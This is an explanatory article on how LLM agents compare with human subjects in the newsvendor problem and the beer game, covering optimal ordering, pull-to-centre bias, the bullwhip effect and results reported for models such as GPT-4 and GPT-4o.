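# How LLM agents compare with people in classic inventory and supply chain experiments

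## The newsvendor problem, the beer game and their best answers

Inventory management means deciding how much stock to buy before knowing how much customers will want. For decades, researchers have used two simple exercises to study how people make these decisions. In the newsvendor problem, a single buyer places one order for goods that lose all their value at the end of the selling period. In the beer game, four players run a supply chain from a shop to a brewery. Each player orders from the next every week, and deliveries take weeks to arrive. Since 2023, researchers have given the same exercises to large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model usually plays as an LLM agent, meaning it acts repeatedly in an environment, through tools or typed decisions, to carry out a task.

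The newsvendor problem and the beer game suit tests of judgement because their rules take a few minutes to explain and each has a good answer that an experimenter can work out beforehand. The experimenter can then measure how many units too high or too low an order is. People have also played both games in laboratories and classrooms for so long that there is plenty of human behaviour to compare with a model's.

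### The newsvendor problem

The name comes from a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning. Papers left over at night are worthless, and a customer who finds the stand empty does not come back. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, a set of inventory tests for language models, credit the problem to an article of 1951 by Kenneth Arrow, Theodore Harris and Jacob Marschak. If the selling price is p, the cost of a unit is c, the order is q and demand turns out to be d, then

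profit = p·min(q, d) − c·q

The seller pays for every unit ordered but earns the price only on units sold, which is the smaller of the order and the demand. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to three language models with a price of 12 francs per unit and, in one condition, a cost of 3 francs per unit. In that condition, an order of 185 units earns 12 × 185 − 3 × 185 = 1,665 francs if demand is 210, but only 12 × 100 − 3 × 185 = 645 francs if demand is 100.

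To find the best order, suppose the seller has settled on q units and is considering one more. The extra unit sells only if demand exceeds q, and then it adds p − c to profit. Otherwise it adds a loss of c. Writing P for probability, the extra unit is worth buying as long as

(p − c) · P(d > q) > c · P(d ≤ q)

Since the two probabilities add up to one, this simplifies to P(d ≤ q) < (p − c)/p. The seller should therefore keep adding units until the probability of meeting all demand reaches (p − c)/p, which is called the critical fractile. Zhao and colleagues write it equivalently as the cost of ordering one unit too few (the lost margin, p − c) divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of ordering one too many (c).

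Liu and colleagues took their main set-up from an experiment with people that Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon published in 2000. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300, so an order of q meets all demand with probability q/300. At a cost of 3, the critical fractile is 9/12, or 0.75, and the best order is 225. At a cost of 9, it is 3/12, or 0.25, and the best order is 75. These orders are about 75 units above and below the average demand of about 150, which makes it easy to spot a buyer who orders near the average, as people tend to do.

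Such a buyer loses nearly the same amount in francs at either cost, but a much larger share of the attainable profit when the cost is high. At a cost of 3, an order of 150 earns 903 francs a round on average, against 1,017 for the best order, a loss of about a ninth. At a cost of 9, it earns 3 francs against 114, a loss of almost all the attainable profit. Percentages of lost profit can therefore mislead when a study compares the two conditions.

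The fractile is a probability, and the order that matches it depends on the shape of demand. Liu and colleagues also ran a version with bell-shaped demand over the same range. Mid-range demand is much more common in that version, so the best orders move closer to the middle, to 184 and 117. "Best" here means the highest average profit. A buyer who dislikes risk might reasonably accept a lower average for a smaller chance of a bad day, and would order less at either cost.

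Experimenters usually repeat the problem for many rounds, 15 in the study by Liu and colleagues. Leftover stock does not carry over, and each round's demand is a new random draw from the same range. The best order is therefore the same in every round, and a buyer who knows the range learns nothing useful from earlier sales.

### The beer game

In the beer game, earlier decisions do affect later ones. *The Beer Game*, by Martinez-Moyano, Rahn and Spencer, traces the game's history to 1956–57, when managers at General Electric were puzzled by a household-appliance factory in Kentucky. The factory would work three shifts, seven days a week, in one year and then lay off half its people two or three years later. The managers blamed business cycles. Jay Forrester of MIT worked through the factory's hiring, production, backlog and inventory week by week and found that the company's own ordering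 habits would produce such swings even if customers bought at a constant rate. He published a three-stage model in 1958. By the summer of 1960 MIT was teaching a four-stage version as a classroom exercise, and the name "Beer Game" first appears in a course document from 1973. MIT's business school now offers the game online for groups of four to four hundred or more.

Customers buy beer from a retailer, the retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor, and the distributor from the factory that brews it. One player runs each of these four stages. The best-known experiment with people, reported in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), used the standard rules. Under these rules, every stage starts with 12 cases in stock, and each step of the delays between stages holds 4 cases or an order for 4. Each week, a case in stock costs $0.50, and a case that a player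 owes a customer but cannot yet deliver costs $1.00. The team with the lowest total cost wins, so each player has reason to keep the whole chain's cost down. Players may not talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Each week, every player first takes in the delivery that has just arrived, and everything else in transit moves one step closer. The player then looks at the incoming order and ships as much as stock allows, counting both the new order and any orders still owed from earlier weeks. Whatever the player cannot ship goes onto the backlog, to be delivered later. The player records the stock or the backlog. Order slips then move one step up the chain, and the player makes the only decision in the game, how many cases to order from the next stage.

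The beer game is difficult because of its delays. *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006), which reports on a computerized version of the game, describes the traditional timing. An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the goods take another two weeks to come back. The factory, which has no supplier, waits three weeks for its own production. Goods that a retailer orders in week 5 therefore arrive in week 9, or later if the wholesaler has run short.

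In the classic version of the beer game, customers buy 4 cases a week for four weeks and 8 cases a week from week 5 on. The players do not know this in advance. Sterman told them the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody would run down their stock before the end.

### Inventory position, the base-stock policy and the bullwhip effect

A player who looks only at stock on hand will misjudge the situation, because more goods are already on order. People tend to neglect these goods, which are called the supply line. A player needs to know the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus the supply line, minus orders owed to customers.

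The base-stock policy is the simplest sound way to use that figure. The player picks a fixed target and each week orders enough to bring the inventory position back up to it. If the target is 28 cases and the position has fallen to 20, the order is 8.

A player who used this rule to restore the inventory position to the target last week will next order exactly what the customer has ordered since. The customer's order lowers the position, the player's own order raises it, and nothing else changes it. A delivery only moves cases from the supply line to the shelf, and shipping goods against a backlog reduces stock and backlog equally. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an equation, in which next week's position equals this week's position plus the player's order minus the customer's order.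 If every stage follows the rule, the orders that reach the factory vary no more than the purchases at the shop.

The table shows what happens to a retailer with a target of 28 when demand jumps, assuming the wholesaler can fill every order in full. Negative stock is a backlog, and the position shown is from just before the retailer orders.

| Week | Cases received | Customers buy | Stock afterwards | Supply line | Inventory position | Order |
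|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 8 |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | −4 | 24 | 20 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | −4 | 24 | 20 | 8 |

The orders match customer demand exactly, but the retailer stays 4 cases behind for good because the target of 28 suited the old rate of sales. Raising the target once, to 32, fixes this. If the retailer does so in week 5, it orders 12 cases that week and 8 every week after, and the backlog is gone by week 9. A retailer who sees the empty shelf in week 7 and has forgotten the 20 cases in transit will order far more.

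The bullwhip effect occurs when swings in orders grow from the customer's end of a supply chain to the factory's. To measure it at one stage, Long and colleagues divide the variance of the orders sent by the variance of the orders received, while Zhao and colleagues use standard deviations. A ratio above 1 means amplification on either measure, but a ratio of 3 in standard deviations equals a ratio of 9 in variances.

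Some amplification is defensible. The retailer's single order of 12 is a small example, and the effect becomes larger when a player keeps revising the target in the light of recent sales. Long and colleagues analyse a simplified chain in which each stage moves its forecast a fraction λ of the way toward the latest order it received and aims for an inventory position of θ weeks of forecast demand. If customer demand is random and independent from week to week, the variance of the retailer's orders is

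1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ²/(2 − λ)

times the variance of demand. With θ = 4 and λ = 0.2, a fairly sluggish forecast, the factor is already about 3.3, and further stages enlarge it again. A player who has no idea what customers will do has a decent reason to revise forecasts. So the classic game, with its unannounced jump, cannot by itself separate poor judgement from sensible forecasting.

Croson and Donohue ruled out this explanation by telling every player that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, each number equally likely, and leaving that statement on the board at the front of the room throughout. Players then have nothing to forecast and can keep their target fixed, so theory predicts no bullwhip effect. Any amplification in that version must come from the players' decisions.

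The benchmark for the classic version is rougher. Sterman considered the true optimum too complicated to calculate, so he searched by computer for the cheapest rule of one simple type. The best rule gave a total team cost of $204. By comparison, a team that kept the opening 12 cases at every stage for 36 weeks would pay $864. The $204 rule is a base-stock policy. Each stage orders a fixed forecast plus the full gap between 28 cases (20 at the factory) and the sum of its stock and supply line. If the forecast stays at the opening 4 cases, the effective target is 32 cases, or four weeks of demand at the new rate of 8. The factory's target is 24, or three weeks. These targets work very well if demand settles at 8, but no player knew that it would. The benchmark therefore relies partly on hindsight, and a team that spends moderately more than $204 has not necessarily played badly.

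Sterman collected 48 games with 192 players, who kept their records by hand, and discarded all but 11 games because of bookkeeping errors. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the remaining 44 players, if anything, make human performance look better than it was. Croson and Donohue's 88 business students played on computers that did the bookkeeping. Long and colleagues compare language models with more than 100 Georgia Tech students who played over several years under the same conditions as the models.

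### How a language model plays

A language model takes in and produces text, so it needs software, called a harness, to play either game. The harness tracks stock, orders and costs, describes the situation to the model in a prompt, finds the order in the reply and advances the simulation to the next round.

Liu and colleagues' newsvendor prompt resembles the instruction sheet of a laboratory experiment. They tell the model that it is taking part in a newsvendor experiment and must decide how many "wodgets" to order. They give it the price, the cost and the range of demand, state that leftovers are worth nothing, and set the goal of maximizing cumulative profit. They also instruct it to weigh the risk of ordering too much against that of ordering too little, and to explain its reasoning. From the second round on, the harness adds the previous order, the actual demand, that round's profit and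 the running total. In a second condition, the researchers added the critical fractile formula to the instructions so that they could distinguish a model that lacks the formula from one that has it and still orders a different quantity.

In the beer game, each stage gets its own copy of the model with its own prompt. The retailer's prompt from Long and colleagues gives the usual two costs and the delays, which in this version are one week for an order and two for a shipment. It also gives the current stock, the backlog, the incoming order, the retailer's last order and the last delivery. It omits future customer demand, which human players aren't told either, and it omits the situation of the other three stages unless the experimenter chooses to share it. *The GenAI Beer Distribution Game Simulator*, a public web page where four copies of a model play the game, lets visitors turn on this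 sharing and change the delays, the costs and the pattern of demand.

Human players in the standard beer game know that the team's total cost decides who wins, and they have a little money at stake. Sterman's players each put $1 into a pot, and Croson and Donohue paid theirs between $5 and $25 depending on results. A model has only the goal stated in its prompt. Long and colleagues instruct the retailer to minimise "your total supply chain costs", which could mean the retailer's own costs or those of the whole chain.

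The harness must also turn the reply into a number. Long and colleagues require the reply to start with a short, machine-readable line giving the order quantity, and they forbid any text after it. A model that follows these instructions cannot write out its calculations in the answer, so models that reason at length before answering have an advantage. The newsvendor prompt asks for an explanation, which leaves more room for calculations. Some models fail at this stage for reasons unrelated to inventory. Microsoft's Phi-4 and a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

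A model's replies also involve chance. Most harnesses let the researcher set a "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. Liu and colleagues set it to 1.0 to allow some of the variation found among people. Because the same prompt can then produce different orders, one playthrough shows little, so they repeated each condition ten times with different sequences of demand. Long and colleagues ran the same game with the same demand thirty times.

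Memory is the largest difference from a human player. Between calls, a language model retains only what the harness puts back into the prompt. Zhao and colleagues supply a running list of the agent's recent observations and orders. People in Sterman's experiment had a similar record sheet, with their stock and orders for every week, and could add up what was still on its way to them. The retailer's prompt from Long and colleagues has a fixed line for the last order only and a separate slot for information about goods in the pipeline. With a delay of three weeks or more, one past order is not enough to reconstruct the supply line. Unless the harness fills the pipeline slot or keeps the earlier weeks in the prompt, the model cannot calculate its inventory position, even if it understands the base-stock policy.

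## Ordering too close to average demand

A buyer in the newsvendor problem only has to balance ordering too much against ordering too little, with no deliveries to track or other players to second-guess. People consistently order too little of a high-margin product and too much of a low-margin one. Their average order falls between average demand and the most profitable order, a pattern researchers call pull to centre.

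### What people order

*Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) gave the first clear demonstration that people order too close to average demand. The study recruited 34 MBA students at Duke University but lost one student's data to a computer error. Each student made 30 decisions, half at a cost of 3 francs per unit and half at 9, with the same price and range of demand that Liu and colleagues later gave to language models. Students could test any order in the software, which showed the range of possible profits and the chance of running short. After each round, they learned the demand and their profit. One student, chosen at random, was paid their winnings in dollars.

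At a cost of 3 the students ordered 177 on average, against a best order of 225. At a cost of 9 they ordered 134, against 75. A simple score expresses how far a buyer has moved from average demand toward the best order:

adjustment = (q − m)/(q* − m)

Here q is the order, m is average demand and q* is the best order. The score is 0 for a buyer who always orders average demand and 1 for a buyer who always places the best order. The students scored 0.36 at a cost of 3 and 0.21 at a cost of 9. Schweitzer and Cachon report that the students lost 5% of expected profit at the lower cost and 61% at the higher cost as a result.

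Students made this error from the start. First orders averaged 178 among those who began with the cheap product and 140 among those who began with the expensive one, and fifteen rounds of feedback did not detectably change the averages. Teaching also made little difference. Schweitzer and Cachon ran a second experiment with 44 students who had spent a two-hour class on the newsvendor problem the year before, knowing it would be on the exam. Those who faced the same range of demand ordered an average of 187 of the cheap product and 142 of the expensive one.

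Other studies have found the same result. *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a 2021 repeat of the first experiment, with 40 students at each of two universities. Average orders were 196 and 131 at Cornell, and 178 and 134.5 at the University of Texas at Dallas. The report also lists earlier studies that found the same pattern among first-year undergraduates, professional purchasing managers and online workers. The pattern persisted in a version with 100 rounds and in one with only three possible orders. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) pooled 24 papers and confirmed that the pull to centre is very stable, but the difference in its strength between high and low margins varied significantly across studies.

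Individuals vary widely around these averages. Based on the standard errors in Davis and Flicker's report, the Cornell students' average orders had a standard deviation of about 46 units at a cost of 3. One standard deviation above the group average is 242, well above the best order, so a fair number of these students probably ordered too much. In Schweitzer and Cachon's second experiment, with demand between 1 and 300, the median adjustment score was 0.67 at a cost of 3 and exactly 0 at a cost of 9. Moritz, Hill and Donohue (2013), in *Individual differences in the newsvendor problem*, tested experienced supply chain professionals as well as people from a business school. They linked some of the variation in ordering to cognitive reflection, the habit of checking an intuitive answer before giving it.

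### Why orders end up near the middle

Risk aversion, the most obvious explanation, cannot account for both results on its own. It lowers orders at both costs, which explains the 177 but not the 134. A dislike of losses or of waste fails for the same reason. A dislike of empty shelves raises orders at both costs, which explains the 134 but not the 177. A theory could combine a fear of waste with a fear of empty shelves, but it would also have to explain why the dominant fear changes with the cost.

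Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, offers such a reason. It holds that people are cautious when choosing among gains and take risks to avoid losses. Losses are common when a unit costs 9 francs and sells for 12, so buyers might gamble on a large order. Schweitzer and Cachon tested this by moving demand to between 901 and 1,200 for some of the trained students. Even the worst case, an order of 1,200 units at a cost of 9 with demand of only 901, then leaves a profit of 12 francs. When no order can lose money, prospect theory predicts orders below the best quantity at both costs. The students ordered 1,093 when 1,125 was best, as the theory predicts, but they ordered too many, 1,022, when 975 was best. However, the test assumes that people measure gains and losses from the money they already have. Someone who regards a disappointing profit as a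 loss might still gamble.

Schweitzer and Cachon were left with two explanations that fit all their results. In the first, buyers anchor on average demand, the most prominent number available, and then adjust too little toward the best order. In the second, buyers want to keep the gap between their order and actual demand small, because they see it after every round as leftover stock or missed sales. An order of 150 makes the average gap smallest at either cost. Both explanations fit the first-round orders as well as the later ones, and data on average orders can't distinguish between them. Anchoring is also more a description than a full explanation, because it doesn't specify how far a buyer will adjust.

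Random error can produce similar average orders even if buyers are not drawn toward average demand. Rudi and Drake's *Observation bias effects on level and adjustment behavior* credits this point to a 2008 article by Su. Suppose the best order is 225, and a buyer aims for it but makes random mistakes, with costly mistakes rarer than cheap ones. If orders must lie between 0 and 300, the buyer can order up to 225 units too few but only 75 too many, so the average order falls below 225. When the best order is 75, the larger possible mistakes are on the high side, so the average order rises above 75.

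Random errors would have to be very large to explain an average order of 177, though. In the usual model, the probability of an order grows exponentially with its expected profit. For uniform demand, this gives a bell curve around the best order, cut off at 0 and 300. An average of 177 then requires orders with a standard deviation of about 77 units, close to the 87 that would result from choosing orders completely at random. If errors of that size were independent from round to round, most would cancel over 15 rounds, and the students' individual averages would have a standard deviation of about 20. Schweitzer and Cachon's test statistics imply 42. Their students also repeated the previous round's order 64% of the time, which independent errors would almost never produce. Random errors may well contribute, but people's errors seem to persist from one round to the next.

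Overconfidence is another possible explanation, for which Liu and colleagues cite Ren and Croson (2013). Buyers may be too certain about demand. A buyer who has read that demand runs from 1 to 300 but feels that it will fall between 100 and 200 would order 175 at a cost of 3 and 125 at a cost of 9. These orders are close to the human averages of 177 and 134, but no single range centered on average demand gives both averages. The first implies a range of roughly 97 to 203, and the second implies 118 to 182. This explanation also requires buyers to remain overconfident even though the software shows them the true probabilities on request.

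Several of these causes probably operate at once, in proportions that vary from person to person. Anchoring on the mean, random error and overconfidence all leave the average order between average demand and the best order, and cannot push it past average demand. This shared limit is useful for judging language models.

### What three older models ordered

Liu, Chen and Zhong's December 2025 paper is still the most detailed account of language models in Schweitzer and Cachon's version of the problem. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o, as well as LLaMA-8B, a small model that they ran on their own machine. They used uniform, bell-shaped and lognormal demand distributions, the last of which has a long tail of unusually high demand. All three models are old by now, so the results describe how an earlier generation behaved.

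The table gives average orders when the prompt did not include the critical fractile formula. The last column shows how much more a buyer orders at a cost of 3 than at a cost of 9, and is calculated from the unrounded averages.

| Demand | Buyer | Order at cost 3 | Order at cost 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Best order | 225 | 75 | 150 |
| Uniform | People (Schweitzer and Cachon) | 177 | 134 | 43 |
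| Uniform | GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 7 |
| Uniform | GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 7 |
| Uniform | LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −11 |
| Bell-shaped | Best order | 184 | 117 | 67 |
| Bell-shaped | GPT-4 | 181 | 176 | 5 |
| Bell-shaped | GPT-4o | 170 | 158 | 12 |
| Bell-shaped | LLaMA-8B | 154 | 154 | 1 |
| Lognormal | Best order | 165 | 135 | 30 |
| Lognormal | GPT-4 | 168 | 164 | 5 |
| Lognormal | GPT-4o | 166 | 139 | 27 |
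| Lognormal | LLaMA-8B | 145 | 147 | −2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models reproduced the human bias and sometimes amplified it. For uniform demand, the orders were indeed too low at a cost of 3 and too high at a cost of 9. But the last column suggests that the models made a different error from people. People responded to the cost, though much too weakly, while GPT-4 hardly responded at all and LLaMA-8B ordered more when units cost more. A buyer who ordered about 178 every round, whatever the cost, would have produced nearly the same averages as GPT-4. GPT-4's order of 181 for bell-shaped demand was only 3 units from the best, but this too was a coincidence, since it ordered 176 when it should have ordered 117.

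The models' orders at a cost of 9 do not fit the definition of pull to centre either. With uniform demand, all three averages are above 150, which puts them above average demand, while the best order is below it. Anchoring on the mean would not produce such orders, nor would random error around the best order or overconfidence. The table's figure of 139 for GPT-4o with lognormal demand looks doubtful. It would be close to the best order, but other scores that Liu and colleagues report for the same condition imply an average nearer 148.

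Those other scores are adjustment scores. Liu and colleagues print the formula upside down, as (q* − m)/(q − m). By that formula GPT-4's order of 182 would score 2.3, but their table has 0.41 and 0.45 for the two sequences in which the model met the costs. These values fit (q − m)/(q* − m). On that reading, GPT-4 scored about −0.33 at a cost of 9, which means it moved away from the best order. The students' adjustment score at that cost was 0.21. The table instead lists a human score of −0.27, which comes from a different measure in Schweitzer and Cachon's paper, of how orders changed in response to the latest demand.

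The mistake is expensive. When demand is uniform up to 300, an order of q units sells about q − q²/600 of them on average. At a price of 12 and a cost of 9, expected profit is therefore roughly

12(q − q²/600) − 9q = 3q − q²/50

The best order, 75, earns about 112 francs a round, and the average human order, 134, earns about 43. LLaMA-8B's average order loses about 27 francs, GPT-4o's 64 and GPT-4's 88. (Counting demand in whole units raises each result by one to four francs.) Any order above 150 loses money on average, so ordering nothing would have been better than any of the three models' average orders. At a cost of 3, however, GPT-4's average order earns about 976 francs, compared with 966 for the students' average order and 1,012 for the best order.

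This comparison slightly overstates people's profit because it calculates profit at their average order. With this profit curve, variation around the average reduces average profit by a further 1/50 of the variance. The students' personal averages at a cost of 9 had a standard deviation of about 28 units, which takes another 16 francs off the 43. The models' losses were also larger than the figures above, for the same reason.

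The usual statistical test for the human pattern is whether orders are too low at the high margin and too high at the low margin. A buyer who always orders 150 passes, so the test would not have distinguished weak attention to cost from none. This should temper some broader claims that language models behave like people in operations experiments. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) reports nine such experiments, including Schweitzer and Cachon's, run on a range of models with the instructions written for human participants. The models mostly reproduced the direction of the published effects, but the spread of their answers often differed considerably from the human spread. None were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

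Liu and colleagues also asked the models for their reasons, and "balance" was among the most frequent words. In one round at a cost of 9, GPT-4o responded to high demand by ordering 230 units and said it was balancing profit against inventory risk. The prompt had instructed the models to weigh the two risks, which made this wording likely. Models also sometimes worked out the best order correctly in their explanations but then chose a different quantity. A written explanation is not a reliable record of how a model arrived at a number, but these cases suggest that arithmetic errors alone don't explain some of the orders.

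### What happened when the prompt included the formula

Liu and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that the bias comes from the models' architecture rather than gaps in their knowledge, because errors persisted when the prompt contained the critical fractile formula. *LLM Biases* (Han, Hu and Zhang, 2026) repeats the finding in its review of earlier work, citing persistent deviations "even when the optimal formula is provided". Liu and colleagues' own numbers do not support such a general statement.

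They report average orders when the prompt included the formula and demand was between 901 and 1,200, the range Schweitzer and Cachon used to rule out losses. For uniform demand, the best orders in this range are 1,125 and 975. One of the three models, GPT-4o, made almost no error, ordering 1,126 and 976. GPT-4 ordered 1,112 and 980, which gives adjustment scores of about 0.82 and 0.94. Schweitzer and Cachon's students, who had studied the problem, scored 0.57 and 0.38 in this range. The prompt made this easy by also giving the formula for uniform demand, so the models only had to put in the numbers.

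LLaMA-8B still did badly, again ordering almost the same amount regardless of cost (1,002 and 1,001 units). The first order was 123 units too low, a large error when all possible demand lies within a 300-unit range. Liu and colleagues report the errors as percentages of the best order, 11% and under 3%, which makes them look mild. The model's explanations also contained plain mistakes, such as using a critical fractile of 0.25 instead of 0.75 and then multiplying it by average demand.

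All three are transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly every current language model. A line of algebra in the prompt removed the error from GPT-4o, so the transformer design itself probably does not force orders toward the middle. A more natural explanation is that GPT-4o could apply the rule but did not do so unprompted, while LLaMA-8B could not apply it reliably.

Liu and colleagues changed the range of demand and added the formula at the same time, so the improvement may be partly due to the range. They also ran the formula with the original range of 1 to 300, but for that condition they report trends over the rounds instead of average orders. When the cost was 3, GPT-4o's distance from the best order stayed almost constant, which they interpret as GPT-4o adopting the right answer immediately. A constant error would also produce a flat trend, although their description of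 GPT-4o's concise, formula-driven explanations makes this unlikely. When the cost was 9, GPT-4's distance from the best order grew by about 1.2 units a round.

Risk aversion could still affect orders in the higher demand range, although Liu and colleagues call that range "risk-neutral" and infer that any remaining error cannot come from a dislike of risk. The higher range prevents losses, but profit still varies with demand. An order of 1,125 units at a cost of 3 can earn anything from 7,437 to 10,125 francs, so a cautious buyer would still have reason to order less. Caution could explain GPT-4's shortfall of 13 units at that cost, but not its slight excess at a cost of 9.

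Liu and colleagues base their "paradox of intelligence", the idea that a more sophisticated model may overthink the problem and do worse, on GPT-4's small but real errors. CUHK Business School, where one of them teaches, goes further, saying that smarter models were more likely to act irrationally. The evidence is thin. OpenAI released GPT-4o about a year after GPT-4, and it is far from obvious that the older model was more intelligent. Without the formula, the two models' orders were nearly the same. LLaMA-8B, clearly the weakest of the three models, made the largest errors with the formula. One example of overthinking is also puzzling. Liu and colleagues quote GPT-4 as reducing the formula's 225 to 210 because of the risk of a surplus. They say the cost was 9, but at that cost the formula gives 75. Either the example belongs to the other condition, or GPT-4 had misapplied the formula before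 adjusting the result.

*A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (Chen, Kirshner and colleagues, 2024) offers a less paradoxical way to understand GPT-4. This broader study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 human biases that matter in operations management. According to *AI Thinks Like Us*, a summary from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, ChatGPT showed human-like biases in nearly half the tests. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a calculable answer, but it sometimes showed stronger biases on tasks that called for judgement. The newsvendor problem is a calculation when the prompt includes the formula, but it can look like a judgement task when the prompt omits the formula and tells the model to weigh one risk against another.

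### Models that ordered close to the best quantity

A second 2025 study found nearly the opposite with one of the same models. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) ran the newsvendor problem as a supplement to an auction experiment. They used GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40 simulated buyers per model and 30 rounds. Without special instructions, the models' orders clustered tightly near the best quantity, while human orders varied widely from round to round. Feng and colleagues graph these results but do not list average orders, so the size of any remaining error is uncertain. The contrast with Liu and colleagues' result is still striking, because GPT-4o had no formula in this condition either.

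The two prompts differ in several ways, any of which could matter. Liu and colleagues kept the price and cost the same for 15 rounds and reported the latest demand and profit in each new prompt. In the prompt that Feng and colleagues print, the price and cost change from round to round and no earlier results appear. A model given the first kind of prompt could react to a new demand figure each round, while a model given the second could use only the price and cost, which determine the best order.

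Reacting to past demand would by itself pull average orders toward average demand, which was about 150. If a buyer moves each order part of the way from the best quantity to the last demand figure, the orders will average somewhere between the best quantity and 150. Liu and colleagues found that their models adjusted toward recent demand far more often than people do, which can explain part of the gap between the studies. But reacting to past demand cannot explain why GPT-4o averaged 169 at a cost of 9, because it would not normally push the average order well above 150.

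The form of the answer also differed. Feng and colleagues asked for an integer between 0 and 300, while Liu and colleagues asked for an explanation and drew attention to the two risks. Writing an explanation gives a model room to calculate, which might improve its answer, but it can also lead the model to a compromise, especially if the prompt has already suggested one. Zhang and colleagues found that asking models to reason step by step brought their answers closer to human ones in some experiments and took them further away in others, so there is no safe general rule about its effect.

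In Feng and colleagues' other conditions, the models' orders changed readily with the prompt. The models ordered less when told to be cautious and more when told to take risks. When they received a person's first 15 rounds and were told to continue that person's strategy, their orders became more varied and more like human orders, though still less varied than those of real people. In the auction experiment, models given a record of human decisions behaved more like people, even when told to maximise profit.

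Neither team changed these features one at a time, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown. The best test would be to run both prompts on the same model, then swap the history, the changing costs and the request for reasons between them one at a time. Until then, GPT-4o's average order in either study is better attributed to the model and its prompt together.

### Evidence from newer models

The calculation in Schweitzer and Cachon's version takes one subtraction, one division and one multiplication, which a current reasoning model should handle easily. It is less certain that an agent will recognise that the calculation applies when the problem is presented as a business decision with incomplete information about demand. Research in 2026 has moved toward problems of this kind, but it provides only indirect evidence about pull to centre.

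*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) reports that poor reasoning about chance worsens language models' performance when they solve inventory problems directly, a loss it calls a "hallucination tax". Its remedy is to have the model handle the conversation with the business owner and separate software do the calculation. Schweitzer and Cachon made a similar recommendation for human managers in 2000, suggesting that managers forecast demand and the firm then convert the forecast into an order automatically.

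*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tests a similar division of labour on 1,320 multi-period inventory problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 when it made every decision itself. It scored highest, at 0.538, when it also received the recommendation of a standard ordering rule, which it could override. When the model only estimated demand and the other unknown quantities, and the rule then set the order, the score was 0.501. That gain over 0.494 is smaller than the margin of error of about 0.018. Pull to centre may have played no part in these results, since the problems involve much more than a single order.

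An experiment with gambles suggests that wording can still affect newer models when the stakes stay the same. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* used 25,920 calls to test four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on pairs of gambles. The models tended to take the safer gamble when asked to choose, but to put the higher value on the riskier one when asked to price each. A buyer with stable preferences would not do this. A newsvendor order is also a choice among gambles, so the way a prompt describes the decision could still change how much such models order, even though the arithmetic may no longer be an obstacle for them.

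## Reacting to the latest demand figure

After each round of a newsvendor experiment, the buyer learns how much customers wanted. Many buyers then move their next order toward that figure. Researchers call this demand chasing when the figure carries no new information about demand in the next round. Demand chasing is a different error from ordering too close to average demand, although it also moves average orders toward the average.

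### When a buyer should react

In Schweitzer and Cachon's problem, a demand of 280 today doesn't make high demand more likely tomorrow, so the best reaction is none.

Chasing costs money in two ways. Suppose a buyer moves each order a fraction a of the way from the best order to the last demand figure. Average demand lies about 75 units from the best order at either cost, so the average order ends up 75a units off. Orders also vary from round to round, with a variance of 7,500a². Expected profit falls by 1/50 of the squared distance from the best order, so the average loss per round is

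(75²a² + 7,500a²)/50 = 262.5a² francs

A buyer who orders halfway between the optimal quantity and the last demand figure earns about 66 francs a round less than the attainable profit. That shortfall is 6.5% of the attainable profit at a unit cost of 3 francs and 58% at a unit cost of 9. A buyer who always orders the last demand figure earns about 262 francs a round less, which at the higher cost turns a profit of 112 francs into a loss of 150. In both cases, more than half of the shortfall comes from the variation in orders alone.

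Ignoring the latest figure is a mistake if demand itself can shift. Suppose average demand drifts from week to week in random steps with a standard deviation of c, and each week's demand varies around that average with a standard deviation of n. The best forecast then moves a fraction K of the way toward each new figure, where

K²/(1 − K) = c²/n²

If the average never moves, K is 0. If n is 40, K is about 0.10 when c is 4 and about 0.62 when c is 40. A buyer therefore has to judge how changeable demand is before deciding how much to react to a surprising demand figure.

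People are poor at judging how much to react to the latest demand figure. In *Demand Forecasting Behavior* (2011), Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen asked people to forecast demand in settings that differed in how much the underlying average moved. The forecasters overreacted to their errors when demand was stable and underreacted when it was unstable. Reacting moderately to every surprise would produce both mistakes. A newsvendor experiment with a fixed, known demand range is the most stable setting possible, so it can reveal only overreaction.

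### Why experience teaches people slowly

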